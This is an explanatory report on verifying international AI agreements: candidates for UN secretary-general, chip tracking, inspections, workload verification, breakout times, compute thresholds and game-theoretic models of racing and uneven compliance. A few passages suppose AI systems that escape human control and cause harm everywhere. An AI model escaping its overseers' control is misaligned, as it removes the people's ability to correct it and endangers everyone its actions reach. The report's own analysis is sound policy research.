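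Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development agency, led with eleven votes to encourage and four to discourage, according to ABC News. Two of the four came from permanent members, either of which could veto her. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight votes in favour, one short of the nine needed, and five against, but only one of the five came from a permanent member. Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett of Guyana also had eight in favour, with two permanent members against her. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine head of the IAEA, had seven in favour, with three permanent members against him.

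AI has not been central to Grynspan's campaign. Council on Foreign Relations' *How Rebeca Grynspan Would Lead the United Nations* picks out the themes of mediation, development and reform from an October interview, none of which concerns AI. But she said that the UN had become "risk averse" and should concentrate on what only it can do. That could favour a role in AI, since no other body has every country as a member, or it could justify leaving AI to better-funded institutions. In 2025, when her agency published a report on technology and development, she called for international cooperation on a global AI framework.

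A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated, told AFP on 16 September that the world should regulate AI as it does nuclear weapons, and warned that a third world war would involve both, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). The comparison leaves open which nuclear rules she would apply to AI, since they include inspections, a permanent division between states with weapons and states without, and promises of disarmament. A-Baki describes herself as a good friend of Trump, which might help her in Washington, but he has rejected the kind of global control she seems to have in mind.

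María Fernanda Espinosa, another Ecuadorian candidate, told the Russian state agency RIA Novosti in November that governments were responding to AI too slowly. She thinks the UN is well suited to hosting the discussion, and stressed that many developing countries lack the electricity and networks to use AI at all. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, took part in a UN event for candidates in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* (2026). She has the longest record on the subject, having led work in 2021, as the UN's human rights chief, on a report that recommended moratoriums on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

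The UN Charter has no provision for a failure to agree on a new secretary-general, as Massoud pointed out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* (2026). Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, has said that the Security Council may need "contingency plans", and some diplomats expect one of the current under-secretaries-general to act as caretaker. Guterres wants governments to finish an AI risk framework by November 2027. A caretaker could keep the staff working on it, but would have little authority to press reluctant governments to finish it.

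## How could an agency check that a state is keeping an AI agreement?

Suppose two states agree to keep their training runs below some limit. Each gives an agency a list of its large data centres and a record of what the chips in them have done. The agency must confirm that every listed site did only what is in its record, and that no large data centre is missing from either list.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, breaks the task down further. At a declared site, inspectors have to confirm that the record is true, that the recorded work was allowed, and that the chips did no unrecorded work. They also have to rule out undeclared sites. A state that wants to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to get caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of cheating at declared sites but only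 30% at undeclared ones, the state would use an undeclared site and face a 30% risk of being caught.

Undeclared sites are harder to deal with. Inspectors can count the chips in a building the government has listed, but nothing they find there can prove that no other sites exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, describes a partial solution. The world has a limited number of AI chips, so the more of them an agency can account for, the smaller any secret project can be.

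| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Usable in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Chips missing from the count | Untracked resale and smuggling | Partly; chipmakers must cooperate |
| Registration and inspection | Missing or extra chips at a declared site | Undeclared sites, and what the chips compute | Yes, if the host state grants access |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Small ones, and what the chips compute | Images yes; power records need local cooperation |
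| Usage records and monitoring devices | Undeclared work on declared chips | Undeclared sites | Records yes; most devices are still in development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Projects with few, loyal staff | Yes |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Unpredictable | Yes, for states with capable agencies |

### Following the chips

An agency could record each AI chip at the factory and track it to a registered building. Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer this to searching for secret data centres in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Nearly all the chips come from a few factories. Data centres may be harder to find, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, which may leave no single conspicuous building. If the agency lost track of a factory's output,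 governments could stop production there until the agency had accounted for the chips.

Chips sold before tracking began are a bigger problem. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that researchers can link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify many of the other owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only 15% of the total, although it was not meant to be complete.

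Smuggling is the best evidence of how chips escape the records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers supplied about a third of China's AI compute. If so, they moved about 3% of the world total, or very roughly 600,000 chips. Many of these chips may be doing ordinary commercial work, and China has made no promise to declare them. But a secret site with 10,000 chips would need less than 2% of them.

The estimate also shows that export controls are a limited form of monitoring. A seller can refuse a forbidden customer, but someone still has to check where the chip goes after a lawful sale. The first declaration under a new agreement would also be awkward, because a government would have to admit to chips that its companies had obtained illegally. An amnesty for all chips declared by a certain date would make an honest declaration easier, though the United States might dislike rewarding the buyers.

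### Inspecting the buildings

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to detect any removals. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a state registers 2 million chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them, or 0.5%, to another site. If inspectors check 600 registered chips at random, the chance that all 600 are in place is 0.995^600, or about 5%. They would discover the diversion about 95% of the time, provided that each chip has an identity that is hard to forge.

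This works only for chips on the register. Counting chips also doesn't show what they are computing. Small sites matter more if developers can link them together, and Scher and Thiergart warn that an agency may have to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips. A complete halt is easier to check than a limit, because inspectors can confirm that a building's power is off without understanding the software inside.

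Satellite images help to find large undeclared sites, and the most useful clue is cooling equipment. A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and must shed as much heat, usually through large cooling towers or water-cooled plant, which looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A data centre a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket. In the one study on which Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit, a program that classified buildings identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than this public work, but a state trying to hide a site would also be harder to catch than the owners in the sample, who were not hiding theirs.

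Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre tends to draw a steady load day and night, while demand at most offices falls in the evening. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. An older estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. The same estimate gave 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, about the power used by a site with a hundred H100 chips. Inspectors can therefore use power data to decide where to look, but the list becomes too long when it includes smaller sites.

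### Working out what the chips did

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected, because they need this information for billing and maintenance. An agency could ask for these records immediately. The records would expose a customer who had hidden a large training run from the authorities, but they would be much less reliable if the government and the cloud company were cheating together.

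Software can also try to recognise training from measurements such as power use and network traffic. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such programs have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. If a program wrongly flagged 5% of harmless jobs, it would still raise 500 false alarms at a data centre that ran 10,000 of them. Nobody has published the real false-alarm rate for methods that use power data, and power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

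Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which much of the later work builds on, proposed a stricter test. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a full record of the run. Inspectors would later pick a few segments of the record, repeat the calculations on computers they trusted, and see whether the results matched. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) credits Shavit with a second, simpler check, in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with work that nobody reported.

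Repeating part of a declared run shows that the run took place, but the same chips could also have done other work. Baker and colleagues would therefore have inspectors estimate how much computing a site could have done, subtract the work they had confirmed, and check whether enough was left over for a forbidden run. Even a 2% error in the estimate, across sites with a million chips in total, could lead the agency to overlook the work of 20,000 chips.

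The measurements could come from the AI chips themselves. Many already have security features that can certify which program ran, and no outside device could provide as much detail. But researchers, some with very small budgets, have repeatedly broken major chipmakers' security features, and manufacturers can seldom fix hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

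Separate devices avoid this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. One type copies or fingerprints the data that passes between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a version that records a fingerprint and a time for everything entering or leaving a group of chips. The operator must later show that its declared work would have produced the same traffic. Another type measures electricity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether recordings of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100, could confirm what an operator had declared.

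Engineers could also restrict the chips so that there is less to measure. Large training runs need chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a finished model can answer users' questions over a much slower connection. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast links inside each set and slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, training has become harder to distinguish from use, because a model spends much of reinforcement learning producing answers.

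Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that two companies have begun pilot projects. Amodo, which makes this kind of hardware, is combining network monitoring with repeated calculations on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including failures. A rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, but independent attempts to break the equipment would give a suspicious government grounds to trust it.

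Researchers disagree about how soon any of this could support a treaty. Harack and colleagues think that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the technical methods need years of work, but they are more hopeful about the near term because they think inspectors with generous access to buildings could make up for missing technology. Whether they are right depends mostly on how much intrusion governments would accept, and neither the United States nor China has offered to accept any.

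### Staff and intelligence agencies

A secret AI project needs staff, any of whom might reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. These counts probably omit many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. An agency could regularly interview people in these roles, offer rewards for reports of violations, and protect those who came forward. Interviewees might also accidentally reveal a violation by giving conflicting accounts.

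These methods are available now and can expose cheating at both declared and undeclared sites. They also support the technical checks, since tampering with a monitoring device requires people who could report it. But nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose a small, loyal team and watched it closely. They may also become less effective as AI systems do more of the work of building AI. Construction workers and managers would still know about a project after AI had replaced most of its programmers, but fewer people would have both the knowledge and a reason to object.

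National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the suspected state's permission, by recruiting informants, intercepting communications or breaking into computers. These methods have unpredictable results, and even a very good agency is unlikely to have continuous access to everything that a rival's data centres compute. A government that shares its evidence with an international body may also reveal how it got the evidence and lose the source. States with weak intelligence services would have to rely on what stronger ones told them. Even so, the IAEA has often learned of violations from intelligence that states shared with it.

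Several imperfect methods can add up to a serious deterrent. If three independent methods each have a 40% chance of exposing a secret site, there is a 78% chance that at least one will expose it. The gain is smaller when one precaution helps a state evade several methods at once. Keeping a site small, for example, leaves fewer traces of every kind: less heat, a lower electricity bill and fewer employees.

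### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

An inspector who can confirm exactly how a company trained its model can also learn how to copy it. The model's weights, training data and algorithms are worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and they could help a rival state's armed forces. Even a list of buildings is sensitive if some house military computers, because an enemy could use it to choose targets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and note that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his regime protected itself. Monitoring equipment also arouses suspicion, because a device attached to a rival's chips could be built to spy on or damage them.

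The simplest protections are procedural. The host can escort inspectors, limit interviews to agreed questions and delay a check until the information it would reveal is less valuable. Both sides can examine the design of each monitoring device, take apart a random sample and keep the rest disconnected from the internet.

A more ambitious design lets the agency test a model without anyone on its staff seeing it, and has three steps:

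1. While the chips work, equipment in the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the model, data and program. The code reveals nothing about them, but any later change to the files would no longer match it.
2. The developer sends the encrypted files to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and guard together. Computers there check the files against the code.
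3. The agency's tests run on the files, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the building.

The developer's government controls what leaves the neutral site, so that nobody can take the model, while the agency makes sure that the computers run the tests correctly. Human experts could investigate unexpected results more flexibly than a fixed test could, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this work, because the parties could erase an AI auditor's memory afterwards. The parties would first have to agree on an AI system that they all trusted.

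Parts of this design exist. Some AI chips offer "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden from the computer's owner while an approved program uses it. The UK AI Security Institute has used this technique to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But a pilot between willing partners doesn't show that the chips would withstand an attack by a hostile state, and no neutral data centre of this kind has opened. Military systems will probably remain the hardest case. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of work, inspectors would have only a limited ability to verify compliance with detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons.

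### How quickly could a cheater finish?

Inspectors have to find a violation before it succeeds. Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach the capability the agreement forbids after it starts to cheat. For a single training run, it is the number of operations required divided by the number the chips complete each second.

A forbidden run of 10^26 operations would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. In practice, each chip achieves 40% of that speed because it spends time waiting for data. Together the chips complete 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^18, operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds. With 1,000 chips it would take about eight years. An agency that inspected every suspicious site twice a year would have a fair chance of interrupting the larger project and could almost ignore the smaller one.

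Better algorithms reduce the computing a developer needs to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that the amount needed falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year. The table applies that rate to the example.

| Years of progress | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 290 days |
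|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 290 days | 8 years | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 48 days | 16 months | 1,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days | 80 days | 280 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 32 hours | 13 days | 46 |

The last column should worry an agency most. The original project needs about 10 megawatts, which is around the power use of the smallest site that satellite images reliably reveal. A year later, a state could do the same work in the same time with 1,700 chips and less than 2 megawatts. After three years, it would need only 46 chips.

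The table probably overstates how fast the danger grows. The sixfold rate is an average of past progress and could fall, especially if an agreement slowed research. A secret team would also need time to gather chips and data, and would have to run experiments unless it was copying a known method. Other simplifications make the table understate the danger. It assumes that chips don't improve, and it counts time only from the start of training, although a state could hide chips before the agreement took effect. Even if progress were slower, training time would still fall. At threefold a year, the 10,000-chip run would take only about a month after two years.

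### Compute thresholds and better algorithms

GCSP lists several government texts with thresholds near 10^26 operations, including South Korea's AI law, a Chinese standards framework and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress. The South Korean law also considers a system's capability and its effect on society. In 2024, Belfield described 10^26 as an emerging standard and expected it to rise over time so that it would still cover only a few leading systems.

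Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 is a reason to lower the threshold. A threshold meant to identify the few largest projects can rise as companies spend more, but one meant to stop anyone reaching a particular dangerous capability has to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, it would have to fall tenfold about every fifteen months. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would therefore restore the original level of protection for little more than a year.

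Koopmanschap and Barten found that the thresholds for prohibition in international proposals range from 10^24 operations, in the MIRI draft, to 10^27. About four years of sixfold annual gains would cancel out that thousandfold difference. A low threshold lasts longer, but it covers more developers and smaller sites from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fell, the search for hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail, because an agency could still monitor registered chips no matter how little computing a violation took.

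Compute could remain useful as a first filter. A large training run would trigger tests of what the model can do, and the agency could apply the same tests to smaller models from any developer that controls a large number of chips. This would bring most of the efficient frontier models from known companies back under the rules. It would not help with a secret laboratory, because testers cannot examine a model they don't know exists.

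Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given capability out of reach forever. They think verification can give governments early knowledge of the newest capabilities and time to prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If the defences took longer, governments could try to slow the decline in the computing needed for such a capability by limiting chip production or the large experiments that lead to better algorithms.

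## What happens when some states are monitored and others are not?

An AI agreement can place the same duties on every state and still bind them unequally. Asymmetric compliance means that some states have to follow a rule in practice, while others can break it without being detected or never accepted it. It has three sources, which need different remedies.

Some states may never join the agreement. It would not bind them, so better inspections would not stop them from training whatever they like. Members have to make joining more attractive or penalize staying out, for instance by sharing chips with states that join and withholding them from states that don't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most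 of those countries have little AI hardware, but a complete agreement would have to include them all.

A member may also have sites that inspectors cannot see, such as an undeclared data centre or a military laboratory. Because it has made a promise, the other members can fairly ask it for more access at short notice. They can also threaten a heavier penalty to make up for the low chance of detection.

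Finally, members differ in how well they can keep a secret. In a country with independent courts, a free press and employees who can safely complain, a forbidden training run may become public before any inspector arrives. A government that controls the newspapers and can jail informants runs less risk of exposure. Identical inspections could therefore leave the two states with very different odds of being caught. The remedy is to monitor the closed state more closely, since nobody should want the open one to become more secretive.

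### A game with two states

A simple game shows how much detection an agreement needs. Two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without an agreement, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which both states race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back.

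Now suppose the states sign an agreement under which a state that cheats loses 2 if inspectors detect it. A state facing a restrained rival gets 3 if it complies. If it cheats, it gets 4 minus 2 times the probability of detection. Cheating gains the state 1 before any penalty, so it complies if the probability of detection times the penalty is at least 1.

Suppose inspectors would detect cheating with probability 0.9 in an open country, A, and 0.2 in a secretive one, B. A would get 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 by cheating, less than the 3 it gets if both comply, so it complies. B would get 4 − 0.4 = 3.6, so it cheats, which leaves A with 0. If A cheated as well, it would get 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. A would get 1 with no agreement, so it refuses to sign. B then also gets 1 instead of 3, which gives it a selfish reason to let inspectors in.

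The agreement would work if inspectors raised the probability of detecting B to at least 0.5, or if the parties raised the penalty to at least 5. Raising the penalty would avoid the expense of new inspectors, but the penalty would then exceed everything B could win by racing, and somebody would have to impose it on a powerful state. It would also make a false accusation much more damaging.

The two states don't need equal detection, as long as detection in the harder one to watch is above the threshold for compliance. Suppose journalists and staff would expose a secret project 60% of the time in state A and 10% of the time in state B, and inspectors would catch 45% of the projects that remained hidden. Total detection would be 78% in A and just over 50% in B, which would be enough for both to comply.

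The parties could also reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which type of agreement would least increase the first defector's chance of winning the race. If the payoff from racing alone were 3.4 instead of 4, a detection probability of 0.2 and a penalty of 2 would be enough to deter B.

### Why a state might refuse inspectors

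B might refuse closer inspection, the obvious way to fix the game, even if it intends to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, using a model in which one state may arm and another may monitor it. In each round, the monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces. The arming state can accept the offer while secretly investing in weapons, though this effort may fail. It also decides whether to allow monitoring.

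Openness makes secret arming easier to detect, but it also exposes other military secrets. A deal therefore has to be transparent enough that the inspected state would not get away with cheating, and secure enough that the other state would not prefer to exploit what it learns. If deterring cheating requires a detection probability of 0.5 and the inspected state can safely allow only 0.4, no level of inspection will meet both requirements.

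Without this trade-off between detecting violations and revealing other information, the model always allows a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a violation would leave the two sides where they would have been without a deal, so they would lose nothing by trying one. This challenges the common view that AI agreements must fail because the prize for winning is so large. A larger prize requires better detection, but it rules out a deal only if the necessary inspections would reveal too much else.

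The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when other secrets are kept nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production needs a few large plants, while bomb-making could happen at many military bases. Similarly, counting chips in a commercial AI data centre exposes little of military value, but checking what those chips compute can expose a great deal.

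Inspections pose less of a security risk to a country with a free press and privately owned facilities, because it has less to hide. They pose the greatest risk to secretive states, which most need inspecting. Equal access would therefore be a larger concession for a closed society than for an open one, which makes the difference between them hard to remove by negotiation.

Some of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. It assumes that monitoring costs nothing and never produces a false alarm, but software that tries to recognise AI training can flag innocent work. The evidence is still fairly broad. Coe and Vaynman trace the trade-off through Iraq's weapons programmes, the interwar rivalry and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that leaders would reject intrusive AI verification today but might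 accept it if they believed it was necessary to avoid a race to catastrophe.

### Why a good compliance record can mislead

If states cannot agree on better monitoring, they may sign a weaker agreement instead. In the two-state game, even with detection at 0.2, B would keep any promise if breaking it would gain B less than 0.4. B would then have a perfect compliance record because the treaty required so little of it.

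In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) challenged a group of scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. These scholars blamed violations on ambiguous wording, weak administration and unexpected economic or social change, and recommended help and discussion over punishment. Downs and colleagues accepted the compliance figures but noted that states choose which treaties to sign, so they may comply with little enforcement because they sign only treaties that are easy to keep.

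One way to measure a treaty's depth is by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In one example, two states with 100% tariffs agree to equal cuts, and each punishes a violation by raising its tariffs again. The states value gains in the next period at 95% of gains in the current one. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%.

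The exact figure depends on the payoffs chosen for the example, but the relationship between depth and enforcement holds wherever each side would gain by cheating on the other. If states only need to coordinate, for example on a common format for incident reports, they can cooperate deeply without penalties.

The evidence from arms control is mixed. SALT II, a 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, let the total number of weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Later treaties made deep cuts with little formal enforcement, but Downs and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody knows how many weapons it would have kept without the treaties.

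An AI treaty could easily achieve nearly perfect compliance in the same way. If governments had banned training runs above 10^27 operations in 2026, few developers would have had to change their plans. Such a treaty could still be worth having, because inspectors would gain experience and states would get used to declaring their chips. But its compliance record would provide almost no evidence about whether the same states would obey a limit of 10^24.

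### Why only a few states may join

The two-state game leaves out states that never sign. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce and found that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. A report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) applies the model to ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country benefits from the total clean-up, but its costs rise with the square of its own effort. Treaty members choose the effort that is best for their group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

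| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A country considering becoming the fourth member would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 from the other three's efforts by staying out, so it stays out. In general, a member of a group of size *k* gains (*k* − 1)(3 − *k*)/2 units by staying rather than leaving, where one unit is 400 in this example. The gain is zero at three members and negative above that, so the agreement stops at three, although all ten countries would do far better if they all joined.

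Repeating the game helps only partly. Members could threaten to end cooperation forever after one violation, but a potential cheat would know that they would then want to renegotiate. FAO reports that large agreements survive in the repeated model mainly when the countries had little to gain from cooperating. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, finds that the limit is not always three countries, since three are too many for some problems and 200 are not too many for others.

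These models are less discouraging for AI than they first appear, because the countries are far from identical. The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, and two countries are few enough for a self-enforcing agreement. Barrett's problem becomes more serious as better algorithms let more states reach the frontier.

Outsiders are also more dangerous to an agreement on loss of control of AI than to one on pollution. If eight of ten countries cut their emissions, the air is cleaner. But if one uncontrollable AI system could do harm everywhere, a single capable outsider could undo most of what the members had achieved.

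### How AI races change the picture

Economists and AI researchers have built models specifically of technology races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team draws a random capability level and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Enmity between the teams also varies by scenario. At full enmity, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

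The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when capability can range from 0 to 2.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In a model of an AI race, adding teams usually increases the danger, and reducing enmity between them lowers it. Surprisingly, information can also increase the danger. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, can't tell when the race is close, so they can't cut safety in response.

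This is a warning about publishing capabilities without an agreed limit, since the teams in the model cannot promise restraint. An inspectorate could reduce the problem by reporting whether a state had kept to a limit, but not how capable its best AI system was.

The later paper *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that only unsafe developers bear the risk. They move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but they may suffer a setback and lose what they have gained. Self-interest therefore reduces the need for regulation. This effect would be weaker for AI systems that could escape control, because other countries would share the damage.

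People may also take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Governments have more at stake and more advisers than people in an experiment, but the finding suggests that under uneven monitoring, a member that keeps its promise while others pull ahead may abandon both the treaty and its safety precautions.

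The most likely punishment for cheating on an AI agreement is that the other side starts racing again. In the two-state game, this would cut the cheater's payoff from 4 to 1, so a one-in-three chance of detection would deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a model around this threat and, with slightly different payoffs, finds that a 32% chance is needed. But detection has to come early enough for the other side to respond. Both sides keep adding computing power during a pause, so a state that starts cheating later in the pause catches up faster.

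In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to overtake a paused leader if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it waited a year and 5.7 if it waited two. The shorter this time, the more monitoring the parties need, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months. At the original cost, requiring both states to do the same amount of safety research extends it to 25.5 months, because this makes cooperation more valuable. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start without cheaper monitoring.

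Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The result also assumes that falling behind temporarily is a serious loss. In the main example, the leader would still reach the final milestone first even after the follower had overtaken it. The timing matters most if a state could use a short lead to do lasting damage to its rival.

### When research and talent move abroad

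An agreement can also strengthen the states that stay outside it. MIRI describes how, under its own proposed halt, a government could secretly fund forbidden research in a non-member country, and researchers who lost their work at home could move there. Even a few of them would matter, because Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement, estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI.

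Companies outside the agreement would avoid the cost of complying and could charge less than companies inside it. The firms that lost business would lobby their governments to leave or never join. Members would also have to pay to monitor outsiders, and MIRI expects this to discourage small countries from joining early, when few members would share the cost.

The proposed remedy is to restrict people as well as chips. Under "do-not-assist" rules, a member's citizens and companies could not fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere. Researchers who broke the rules abroad would risk arrest, while those who stayed would receive paid positions in safer fields. Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-members and offer computing power to states that joined. A state that wanted to leave would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters.

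Withholding chips is the most convincing of these measures, because researchers can take ideas across a border but cannot take a data centre. It does not fully solve the problem, since one good idea can replace a lot of hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equivalent to two years of normal progress. MIRI accepts that outsiders might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage this way, but thinks a state with few chips would need many years to do so.

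The rules on people would be much harder to apply evenly. In countries with independent courts, a ban covering teaching and publication would face public challenges, and journalists would report on who had left. A government without those checks could declare the same ban and quietly exempt its own scientists. The research rules could therefore add to the asymmetry they were meant to reduce.

### How long would a monitored state's lead last?

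In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States stopped developing advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, the researchers expected another developer to catch up in a couple of years.

Gan starts from a lead of four to eight months, a range proposed by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development.

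Catching up with a leader that has stopped can take longer than the lead itself, because followers learn from what the leader does and have less to learn as they draw level. Gan gives a formula for this, in which *u* is the progress that the follower gets from the leader divided by the progress it makes through its own research:

catch-up time = lead × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

If four fifths of the follower's progress came from the leader, *u* would be 4 and the catch-up time would be about twice the lead. A six-month lead would then last about a year, compared with six months if the follower learned nothing from the leader. Nobody has measured *u* directly, but a monitored state that stopped alone would probably keep its lead over the nearest follower for months rather than years.

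A non-member with too few chips to train a frontier model could still modify one that others have published for anyone to download. If an agreement limited training but let members publish their newest models, members would lose much of their lead over non-members. Preventing this would require restricting publication, which would hurt poorer countries that use these models because they cannot afford to build their own.

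### When uneven compliance matters less

Some non-members have too few chips to threaten an agreement. Members could leave these states alone as long as they regularly checked that this was still true, since better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a state needs to pose a threat.

A leader may also be able to slow down without stopping. In Gan's main example, the leader stays ahead while using less than 1% of its computing power to improve its models, compared with 50% at full speed. But this reduces the chance of a global catastrophe only from 80% to 72%, because the follower keeps racing throughout the leader's long, slow development.

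Restraint can also be the better choice whatever other states do. The two-state game gives racing a high payoff, but a state that races may lose control of its own AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research and draws people and AI systems away from it. If this extra danger lowers the racing state's payoff by 1.5, a state that races while the other holds back gets 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. A state that races while the other also races gets −0.5, less than the 0 from holding back alone. Each state would then hold back even without inspectors.

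A rival's accident could harm the restrained state too, but this does not by itself favour racing, because the state would suffer the same harm if it raced. Racing could reduce the risk if the winner could stop everyone else's dangerous projects. Much of the disagreement about one-sided restraint is about whether a winner could do that, and whether its own AI would be safe enough for it to try.

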